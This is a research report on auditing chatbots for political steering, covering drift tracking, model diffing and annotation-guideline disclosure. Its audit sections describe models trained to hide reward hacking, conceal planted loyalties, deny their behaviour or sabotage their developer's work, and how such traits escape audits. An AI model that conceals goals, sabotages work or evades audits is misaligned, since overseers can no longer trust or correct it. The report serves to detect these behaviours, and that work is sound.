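Another episode, in July 2025, does suggest that training played a part. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's first. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was built by xAI, so it looked for the company's or Musk's view. Willison and The Decoder (2025) both report that xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis". If xAI's explanation is right, the model had this tendency without an explicit instruction,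 and the company used the prompt to suppress it.

An auditor with access to both versions of a model could separate the two influences by testing every combination of model and prompt:

effect of the prompt = (old model, new prompt) − (old model, old prompt)

effect of training = (new model, old prompt) − (old model, old prompt)

Even clear evidence that training changed a model's answers wouldn't show that the annotation guidelines caused the change. xAI's instructions to its tutors about "woke ideology" were in use by February 2025, but none of these tests links them to a particular change in Grok's answers.

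### Grok since then

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a test by Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. In October 2026, Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. Local politics made only a limited difference. Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, didn't respond to TechCrunch in time.

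Web search seems to account for much of Grok's behaviour in this test. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of its answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found that some requests to Grok contained extra instructions the user couldn't see. An auditor who supplies a system prompt through a developer interface therefore can't assume that the model receives no other instructions.

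The Convovo study tested only one version of Grok, so it gives a starting point for tracking but can't show whether Grok's answers changed. Posztos (2026) collected material at two dates, February and November 2026, for *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, which compares biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and xAI's Grokipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it.

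Grokipedia moved the biographies of the most conservative politicians to the right and those of the most liberal ones to the left, so a simple preference for Republicans doesn't explain this pattern. Posztos also checked for a specific motive and found no extra bias in the biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. A tracker that recorded only an average lean score would miss most of these shifts, because movements in opposite directions partly cancel out.

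### Drift in other models

Cen and colleagues ran the largest of the early tracking studies. From July to November 2024, they put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily. This cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google. They found that answers changed suddenly on three dates. The change on 2 October affected only GPT-4o and matched a known update from OpenAI. They couldn't explain the changes on 3 and 24 September.

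The 3 September step appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the researchers were using a fixed version of it from June. They also switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so a change in their own software could have caused the step, though they don't report one. When models from rival companies shift on the same day, auditors should check their own test setup before suspecting the developers.

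Studies of political lean have mostly found small moves to the right. *"Turning right"?* ran more than 3,000 tests on versions of ChatGPT and found a significant rightward shift, although all the versions stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass. ZME Science says OpenAI released these versions in 2023. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) also found newer GPT models less left-leaning, based on 4,000 answers. *Changing Tunes* (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out.

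The models in *Changing Tunes* also hedged more over time, which could by itself move a left-leaning score towards the middle. The measured drift may depend on the language of the questions too. *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) points out that studies of drift usually assume it doesn't.

Tracking can cover refusals as well as political lean. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 subjects. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse more content about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse content about abortion medication while Texas legislators were passing a bill on it. Metaxa and Engler report that the refusal rate returned to normal a week later. OpenAI had announced neither change.

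The timing is suggestive, but Metaxa, who worked on both publications, and Engler accept that it doesn't prove a cause. Dai and colleagues sorted their subjects into 52 categories. An auditor who tested each category separately at the 5% level would expect two or three false alarms each round, and could usually find a news story that fits one.

### Three unannounced changes in a month

Most of these studies used developer interfaces, but Vasilyev used the ordinary chat apps. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked five chatbot set-ups to rate the long-term effects of 40 actions by the last four US administrations on a scale from −5 to +5. He also asked them to rate 15 hypothetical reforms. The services behind three chatbots changed during the month.

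| Chatbot | When | What changed in the answers | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days in September | Longer comments; twice as many zero ratings for presidential actions | A later knowledge cutoff, if the user asked for it |
| Mistral | From 27 September | Milder ratings and much lower confidence | A renamed option in the menu |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Ratings closer to zero, more doubt and less confidence | Nothing |

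The Opus episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 didn't change during the month, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause. The episode could easily have looked like steering. All five set-ups rated Obama's and Biden's actions positively on average and Trump's negatively, so the gap between the parties shrank when Opus's ratings moved closer to zero. A tracker that recorded only this gap would have shown a sudden move to the right, even though Opus had become more neutral about all four administrations.

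Vasilyev also measured how much the ratings varied when nothing in particular had happened. Ratings from two identical requests on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. From one day to the next, the difference grew by 0.08 to 0.20, most likely because he shuffled the order of the items each day. Over the following 24 days it grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14, except for Mistral. Since shuffling probably affected the ratings about as much as several weeks of drift, auditors should use the same set of item orders for every version they compare.

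### Clean accounts and real users

Trackers usually work through a developer interface or a new account with no history, so that earlier conversations don't affect the results. But most people use chatbots that remember things about them. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a test of how this memory affects the answers. The center recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, a browser extension submitted the same political questions to ChatGPT through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

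Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without labels showing which answers drew on memory. The researchers asked each question twice under each setting to measure how much two answers differ by chance. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

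With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary, and the researchers plan further audits.

That figure lends some support to OpenAI's objection to the Convovo study, in which its model almost always picked a Democrat. But the two studies used different questions as well as different products. Convovo ordered the model to choose, while the Princeton participants asked ChatGPT for advice and left it free to decline.

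A clean account is still better for tracking, because its history doesn't change between tests. The Princeton effect is also small enough that a clean account probably gives a fair estimate of ChatGPT's average slant, at least if ChatGPT's users are politically balanced. But shifts towards each user's own side largely cancel out in an average, and a clean account can't detect them. If a developer changed the memory system so that Republicans and Democrats received increasingly different answers, a tracker using clean accounts would record no change.

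Longer conversations may widen the difference. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users who had various political views but never stated an ideology, and both ChatGPT and Grok adjusted to the politics they inferred. Auditors could check for this by tracking a few simulated users with fixed histories alongside the clean account. Turning memory off in a real account isn't a full substitute for using a clean one, because the chatbot often still has access to the user's name and approximate location.

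### Dating a guideline change

A new guideline affects answers only after the developer has trained and released a model under it, so any break in the answers would appear at that release rather than on the guideline's date. Apple issued its revised guidelines in March 2025, but outsiders don't know which later release would show any effect. Without answers recorded before that release, nobody can run the test now. Even with those answers, a break would show when the model's answers changed, but not that the guideline caused the change.

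A developer could also avoid a clear break by changing the model gradually. If each release were one point less even-handed than the last, a test with 1,350 pairs would probably miss every step, but comparing the first version with the sixth should detect the total five-point change. Auditors should therefore compare each new version with both the previous one and the oldest on record.

If the developer has applied a partisan rule since the first release, there would be no earlier version without it to compare with. Tracking would show no change in a Chinese model that has always described Taiwan in official terms, or in an American model trained from the start to favour one party. Stable answers are therefore evidence only against recent steering, and auditors who suspect an older slant need to compare the model with something other than its own past.

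## Can comparing two models reveal steering?

Auditors who suspect a long-standing slant can compare the model with another one. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show which lines differ between two versions of a program. The two models can be rivals, or the same model before and after a stage of training. Some methods compare only the models' answers, while others compare their internal activity, which requires access to their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

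Unlike a fixed questionnaire, diffing doesn't require the auditor to know in advance what to look for. For example, a good diffing method should list a slant on Taiwan among the differences even if no one asked about Taiwan.

### Comparing answers

The simplest method has one language model read the answers of two others. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, another model listed how the two answers differed. Software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as that model A uses more tables. A judge model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, which gave two figures for each:

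frequency = prompts on which the judge saw the difference / all prompts

accuracy = prompts on which the difference went in the predicted direction / prompts on which the judge saw it

The researchers compared this with a more elaborate method, which runs both sets of answers through a separate model and looks for features that are active more often in one set. The simple method did about as well on both figures, and its descriptions were usually easier to use. For example, when they compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method found that the newer one organised information in tables. The feature-based method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. A count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change nobody had documented.

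Kempf and colleagues also tested models with a known difference. One had learned to give risky financial advice, and both methods detected this. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100%, although the behaviour appeared on only 3.4% of prompts. Another model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this and instead picked up side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. The assumption never appeared in the answers, because few of the prompts could have brought it out.

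A political slant could go undetected in the same way. If one prompt in 500 concerned the minimum wage, 1,000 prompts would provide only two pairs of answers on it, probably too few to form a group. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that suit the behaviour being studied. For a political audit, that means several hundred political questions. The auditor still has to choose the subjects, but doesn't have to guess which way the model leans or how the slant appears.

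Some political differences are large enough to find by asking a model questions and checking its answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong, Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts drawn from an OpenAI model. The Qwen models often refused or made false statements, but sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so ignorance can't fully explain the false statements. The researchers had picked the questions on which Qwen did worst, so the results don't show how common refusals and false statements are.

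### Features and crosscoders

To find differences that rarely reach the answers, an auditor has to look inside the models. The individual numbers that a layer produces usually have no clear meaning by themselves. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Tam used on Llama, therefore rewrites the layer's whole list of numbers, h, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

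Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature, and z₁ is how active that feature is. For any piece of text, nearly all the z values are zero. In a sentence about raising the minimum wage, the few active features might correspond to pay, legislation and percentages.

Two models' dictionaries can't simply be laid side by side, because the first feature in one has nothing to do with the first feature in the other. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for both models. It takes in both models' activity on the same text, calculates a single set of z values, and uses them to rebuild each model's activity from that model's own directions. Every feature therefore has two directions, d_A in model A and d_B in model B. If d_B is very short, the feature contributes almost nothing to model B and belongs mainly to model A. The relative decoder norm expresses this as a number between 0 and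 1:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

The double bars stand for length. A feature with a length of 0.8 in model A and 0.1 in model B has an R of 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. Equal lengths give an R of 0.5, which indicates a shared feature. A value near 0 indicates a feature that belongs to model B.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder of this kind on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (model A) and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (model B). The 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of 0.888, and the 500 most specific to Qwen averaged 0.165. Even these extreme features still had a noticeable direction in the other model, because the training objective penalises errors in reconstructing either model's activations. A feature that helps with both models reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one, so the crosscoder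 tends to learn shared features and miss the differences an auditor wants to find.

Their solution, the dedicated feature crosscoder, divides the dictionary in advance. It reserves 5% of its 131,072 features (about 6,554) for Llama and another 5% for Qwen, and leaves the other 90% for both. A feature reserved for one model has a length of exactly zero in the other. This design forces R to be 1 or 0 for reserved features, so R is no longer evidence that a feature is unique to one model.

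Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added a separate check. They trained a simple mathematical translation between the two models' activity and used it to translate a feature from one model into the other. They then pushed both models' activity along that feature as the models wrote. (Researchers call this "steering", which is unrelated to a developer's political steering.) Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a feature whose effect doesn't carry over scores 5. Reserved features scored 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's most exclusive features.

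### Political features in Qwen and Llama

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activity from the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations. The two models split text differently. One might treat "1989" as a single piece, and the other as "198" and "9", so the researchers matched stretches of text that read the same and compared the activity at the end of each.

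One of the features reserved for Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers amplified the feature, Qwen produced text resembling propaganda, and when they suppressed it, Qwen gave a more truthful account. They also found narrower features for the official positions on Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and the charge that China traps poorer countries in debt. One of the features reserved for Llama represented American exceptionalism. When it was amplified, Llama strongly asserted American superiority instead of giving a balanced answer.

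The researchers tested the two main features on 30 prompts each, at several strengths, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers for ideology and coherence. In the model that had the feature, stronger amplification produced more ideological answers, which stayed coherent. The same feature had almost no effect on the other model. When the prompts concerned other countries, the amplified models still brought up the Chinese Communist Party or the United States, so the features didn't just represent propaganda or national pride in general.

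The features this method found varied from run to run. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated crosscoders on this pair of models, with different random starting points or different numbers of reserved features. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese features in only two or three. A standard crosscoder produced a single, less exclusive version of the party-alignment feature. An auditor who ran the method once and found no feature about Taiwan could easily have missed one.

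The researchers also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model and found another party-alignment feature. DeepSeek built that model on a Qwen3 model, so this isn't a fully independent confirmation. They also found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier work had led them to expect the Chinese political features but not the copyright feature, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find features nobody was looking for.

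### What a political feature shows

Such a feature shows that two models differ, but not that anybody intended the difference. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features came from, and say in Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) that such behaviour could result from deliberate training decisions or emerge unintentionally from the data. Qwen could have acquired the party-alignment feature from state media in its pretraining text, from annotation under the Chinese standards, or from both. Llama's feature could easily come from the large amount of patriotic American writing on the internet, and nothing in the experiment suggests that Meta asked for it.

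Suppressing the party-alignment feature changed Qwen's answer, so the feature was affecting what Qwen normally writes. Suppressing the American exceptionalism feature had no notable effect on Llama, whose unaltered answer was already balanced. The Llama result is therefore evidence of what the model can write when someone amplifies the feature, but not that Llama's users receive slanted answers. The partisan text that Tam produced from another Llama model is similar evidence.

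A comparison also can't reveal a lean that both models share. If Llama and Qwen both favoured a higher minimum wage, the crosscoder would tend to put the relevant feature in the shared part of the dictionary, where an auditor looking for differences would ignore it. This is a serious limitation because most chatbots that researchers have tested lean left, at least on American issues. An auditor can reduce the problem by comparing a model with several others whose measured leans differ, but no available model is a neutral reference.

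Reserving features for each model usually adds false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on simulated data containing 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The dedicated crosscoder found more of those 102 than the standard one did, but it usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it wrongly assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. They accept this trade-off because in a safety audit, missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

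In real models, most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to one model didn't match any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers had a language model describe the features, picked out those whose descriptions sounded concerning, and tested them by pushing the models along those features. If 20 of the roughly 13,100 reserved features had real political effects, and the automated filter caught all 20 but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the auditor would have about 150 features to test. Only about one in eight of those would have real political effects.

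The auditor's expectations can also affect the filtering step. Someone who expects Chinese propaganda will notice descriptions that mention the Communist Party, and might pass over one that mentions wages. To hold left, right and state-directed steering to the same standard, auditors could settle on a list of political terms before seeing any descriptions and apply it to both models.

### Traces of narrow training

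Auditors can use a simpler method when they have the same model before and after a stage of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes one that needs no dictionary of features. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and calculated, at each of the first few pieces of text:

difference = average of (activity after training − activity before training)

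The difference in activity between the two models often revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. The researchers looked at which words the difference made most likely, and they also added it to the trained model's activity as the model wrote. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the most likely words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added the difference, the model recommended high-growth stocks.

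The method was tested on 33 models whose training was known, including some that had learned false claims about subjects such as abortion in Kansas. GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned. With the activation differences and up to five questions to the models, it identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% without the differences, even with 50 questions. Its description was detailed and largely correct for 30% of the models with the differences and 1% without them.

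The method also worked when the researchers compared the trained model with its pretrained version, even though the difference then included all the ordinary assistant training. This matters to outsiders because developers of open models often publish only the pretrained and final versions.

When unrelated text made up half of the training mix, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the aim. The broad training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. This method would therefore probably miss a political rule in annotation guidelines that affects only a small share of a large and varied set of preference data.

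A developer who slanted a finished model by training it on a final batch of partisan answers would be easier to catch, but detection might still be difficult. The models with false beliefs had each learned from 40,000 documents, and training on fewer documents left weaker traces. Training on 200 economics answers shifted GPT-4.1's politics on many other subjects, but it isn't clear that so few answers would leave a readable trace.

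Crosscoders have more trouble with narrow training. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain that such training changes a model's activity only slightly and on few texts, so a crosscoder can rebuild the activity almost perfectly while ignoring the change. Even the dedicated version usually missed the change. They added a second penalty for failing to rebuild the difference between the two models, and allowed only non-shared features to reduce that penalty. On 10 test models, the revised crosscoder found features that controlled the trained behaviour and performed about as well as activation differences. One of its features was most active on text about abortion votes in Kansas.

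*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes a more direct method, which trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference itself. This method also found features specific to the chat model that people could interpret. Either method gives an auditor a list of separate changes, which could help if a developer had altered a model's politics and its tone in the same update.

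### Blind tests with planted behaviour

All these methods need testing on models where somebody knows the right answer. In a blind test, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design. Its test model had learned to exploit flaws in how answers were scored and to conceal this. Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

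People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that attempted it many times. The investigator succeeded in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. In single runs, it often fixated on an early guess. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and a tool for searching its training data were both key to success.

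AuditBench extends the design to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 planted behaviours, each trained in four ways. Two are political: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and scepticism towards specific AI laws. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run by listing ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

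| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus large batches of unfinished text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus pushes towards honesty in the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

The best tool in this test didn't need access to the model's weights. Tools that used the weights raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made little difference or did harm on the others. Pushing models towards honesty led them to admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

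A sparse autoencoder helped an investigator detect one model's scepticism of AI laws. Through conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs. This rose to eight with a list of the autoencoder's active features, some of which concerned regulation and criticism of government. But the investigator found it in 15 runs with a tool that supplied the openings of answers for the model to continue, without using the model's weights.

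These results seem to contradict the 91% success rate with activation differences. One likely reason is that AuditBench's internal tools examined each model by itself, while activation differences come from comparing a model with its earlier version, which removes everything the two versions share, and they share nearly everything. The test models also differed. Half of those in AuditBench were trained on a mix of planted and ordinary conversations, which would probably weaken the traces. Until someone runs both methods on the same models, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the comparison.

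AuditBench probably makes the task look easier than a real political audit in one respect. The investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it could make ten guesses. Someone investigating a commercial chatbot doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and it would be reckless to publicly allege steering based on one correct guess in ten.

In a test at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher with two hours and reports from an automated auditor classified all five correctly. The auditor flagged only one saboteur on its own. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 conversations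 per model obscured them.

The choice of reference model also mattered. The two harmless versions behaved more erratically than Anthropic's commercial Claude model, which made the saboteurs stand out less. Treutlein and colleagues report that the automated auditor would have succeeded without help if the commercial model had been the reference. In a political audit, a reference model that gives erratic political answers could similarly hide a slant, and reading the most suspicious individual answers would help guard against this.

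When a behaviour is rare, access to the training data may help more than talking to the model or inspecting its weights. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that a loyalty active only under narrow conditions was hard to detect from a model's outputs alone, and that checking the training data worked better.

### Who can use each method

| Method | What it requires | Open models | Closed models |
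|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Permission to ask both models questions | Anyone | Anyone, while both versions are available |
| Activation differences | Weights from before and after the training | Anyone, if the developer released both | The developer or an auditor it admits |
| Crosscoder | Weights of both models | Anyone with suitable computers | The developer or an auditor it admits |
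| Searching training data | The data | Anyone, if the developer published it | The developer or an auditor it admits |

Computing needs aren't the main obstacle to comparing open models. Jiralerspong and Bricken collected the activity for each comparison in about a day on three high-end processors, then trained each crosscoder in another day on one processor. Describing the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment, which would be a larger burden for a small research group.

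Outsiders can compare closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only by their answers. Once a company withdraws an old version, they have only the answers they already saved from it. They also can't always use the best tools from AuditBench, because a commercial service may not let customers submit unfinished text outside the chat format.

Developers can compare any model versions they have kept. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests during training. As of March 2026, however, the company hadn't applied the dedicated crosscoder to its most advanced models. A developer's own checks could catch an accidental slant or an employee's unauthorised change. They offer the public little protection against a slant that the developer wants, because only the developer's employees can look inside the model.

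An outside auditor given access by the company could compare copies of a model from before and after each stage of post-training. If a feature for one party's arguments became much stronger during preference training, pretraining text could not fully explain the feature's strength. The auditor would then have good reason to examine that stage's preference data and the guideline the annotators followed.

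## What would publishing the guidelines reveal, and who can require it?

Written instructions to annotators are some of the best evidence of what a developer intended. Outsiders can read them only if the company publishes them, a government or customer demands them, or an insider leaks them.

### What companies could publish

The table starts with what companies release most readily.

| Disclosure | What it could show | What it would leave open |
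|---|---|---|
| High-level principles | The company's stated aims for political answers | How graders apply them to a particular answer |
| System prompts | Standing instructions to the model | Everything the model learned in training |
| Annotation guidelines, with every dated version | Which answers the company told graders to prefer, and when that changed | Whether graders obeyed |
| Annotators' demographics | Whether the team is lopsided | How the individuals in it grade |
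| Preference data | The choices that shaped the model | Why graders made them |

High-level principles commit a company to very little. "Be even-handed", for example, is compatible with almost any way of grading an answer about the minimum wage. A full guideline contains the examples and edge cases that determine the grade. Its change history may be more informative than any single version, and Politico's story about Apple depended on comparing two versions. Dated versions would also help people who track a model's answers, because they need outside evidence of when to look for a shift.

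Items further down the table generally reveal more, except demographics, which Orlikowski and colleagues found to be a weak predictor of how a person will grade. Annotators' political views might be a better predictor, but a company would first have to ask about them.

Publishing preference data would show outsiders most directly what the model learned from. But companies have the strongest reasons to withhold this data, because rivals could train on it and it may include users' conversations.

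### What companies publish now

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long accounts of how their models should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024, and said then that researchers and data labelers would use it as a guideline for creating training data. Both documents are therefore closer to grading standards than a mission statement would be. But neither company appears to have published the full instructions it gives its annotators.

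xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025, but not its instructions to tutors. Some open developers go further. The makers of OLMo 3 publish its preference data, which is how Ceron and colleagues could measure its political content.

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rated companies on 100 indicators in 2023. One was whether a company disclosed the instructions it gave to data workers, such as annotators. Companies earned about 17% of the available points for data labour that year. The average score across all subjects rose to 58 out of 100 in 2024 but fell to 40 in 2025.

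### Is the published rule the one in use?

A company could publish one document and give its annotators another. The two can also differ innocently, if the published text is out of date or if staff settle hard cases in a chat room, as OpenAI's researchers did in 2022. System prompts can have the same problem. For example, Convovo found hidden instructions in some requests to Grok.

Even complete and honest guidelines need interpreting. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models trained on written principles to judges, who must apply general rules to cases nobody foresaw.

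Preference data offers a way to check, because a rule that graders follow should show up in their choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a method for recovering rules from such data. It looks for a short list of written rules with the highest agreement, where:

agreement = choices a model reproduces by following the rules / all choices in the data

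A language model reads each pair of answers and the annotator's choice, then suggests rules that would explain the choice, such as a preference for the politer answer. The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. For each remaining rule, a model goes through every pair and either picks the answer the rule favors or marks the rule as irrelevant. The method drops rules that don't help to reproduce the annotators' choices and ranks the rest by correct picks minus incorrect ones. The top-ranked rules form the recovered constitution.

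The researchers reversed 648 human choices to test the method on preferences that a model would normally reject. Without any rules, a model agreed with 34% of the reversed choices. With rules recovered from half of the data, it agreed with 61% of the other half. The method can therefore detect a preference that is contrary to the grading model's defaults.

Another test used PRISM, a collection of conversations on value-laden and controversial topics. Group A came from one region and liked answers from the model Mistral-7B more than other participants did. Group B came from a different region and particularly disliked answers from Llama-2-7B. Rules drawn from A's choices predicted A's choices 77% of the time but B's only 38%. Rules drawn from B's choices predicted B's 61% of the time. A's rules favoured concise answers and B's often favoured more detailed ones, which may be why A's rules predicted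 B's choices less accurately than chance.

The samples were small, with 30 pairs from group A and 80 from group B. Findeis and colleagues also tested each group's rules on the same choices used to derive them, so the 77% and 61% measure how well the rules summarise those choices. The figures would probably be lower for new choices.

The method also can't show why annotators chose as they did, because several sets of rules can fit the same data. Annotators who tend to pick answers that mention small employers might be following an instruction, or they might prefer longer answers.

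Another of the researchers' results suggests that some people reward neutrality without being told to. They tested a rule that favours answers which emphasise neutrality over providing information. In PRISM, the rule was relevant to 46% of comparisons and matched people's choices in 58% of those. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers to their own questions, it was relevant to 10% of comparisons and matched people's choices in 41% of those. An auditor who found a preference for neutral answers in a company's data would need to know how the same people grade without the guideline to tell whether the guideline caused it.

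An auditor looking for political rules would have to change the method's default setting, which discards any rule relevant to less than 10% of the data. Only about 2.3% of the documents in OLMo 3's preference data were labelled as left- or right-leaning, so a political rule would probably not reach the final list unless the auditor separated out the political comparisons first.

An auditor who suspects a particular rule can test for it by comparing annotators' choices before and after a guideline revision. Suppose annotators judge 400 pairs of answers about the minimum wage, and only one answer in each pair mentions small employers. Before the revision, they choose that answer 50% of the time. In 400 similar pairs after the revision, they choose it 60% of the time. The difference of 10 percentage points is nearly three times its standard error of about 3.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.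 If the published guideline contains no rule favoring answers that mention small employers, the company may have left something out.

An auditor could make the check more precise by estimating how much weight a grader gives each criterion, as Gaebler and colleagues did in more recent work. The auditor could then find a grader that favours conservative arguments over liberal ones even though the guideline treats them equally.

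All these checks require a company to disclose its most closely guarded material to prove that what it has published is accurate, so a confidential audit would be more realistic than publication. If a model did the grading, the auditor could also give that model the published text and count how many of the recorded grades it reproduces.

### Federal contracts

No US federal law appears to require developers to publish their annotation guidelines, but the government does set conditions on the language models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows agencies to buy only models that developers have built according to two principles: "truth-seeking", which covers accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality".

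The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. An annotation guideline could count as one of these, though the order doesn't name it. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays for removing the model.

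The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued the details in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB director Vought (2025), set two levels of disclosure.

| Level | What vendors provide |
|---|---|
| Minimum, which agencies must request whenever they seek to buy a language model | An acceptable use policy; a summary of the model, system or data; resources for users; a way for users to report answers that violate the principles |
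| Enhanced, which agencies may request if they need more | Training activities that affect factual accuracy; system prompts; the types of content the vendor filters; results and methods of bias tests, such as paired political prompts; changes by intermediaries; training done abroad; changes made to comply with other governments' rules |

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. The memo doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, and agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they get under a free open-source licence. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides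 otherwise.

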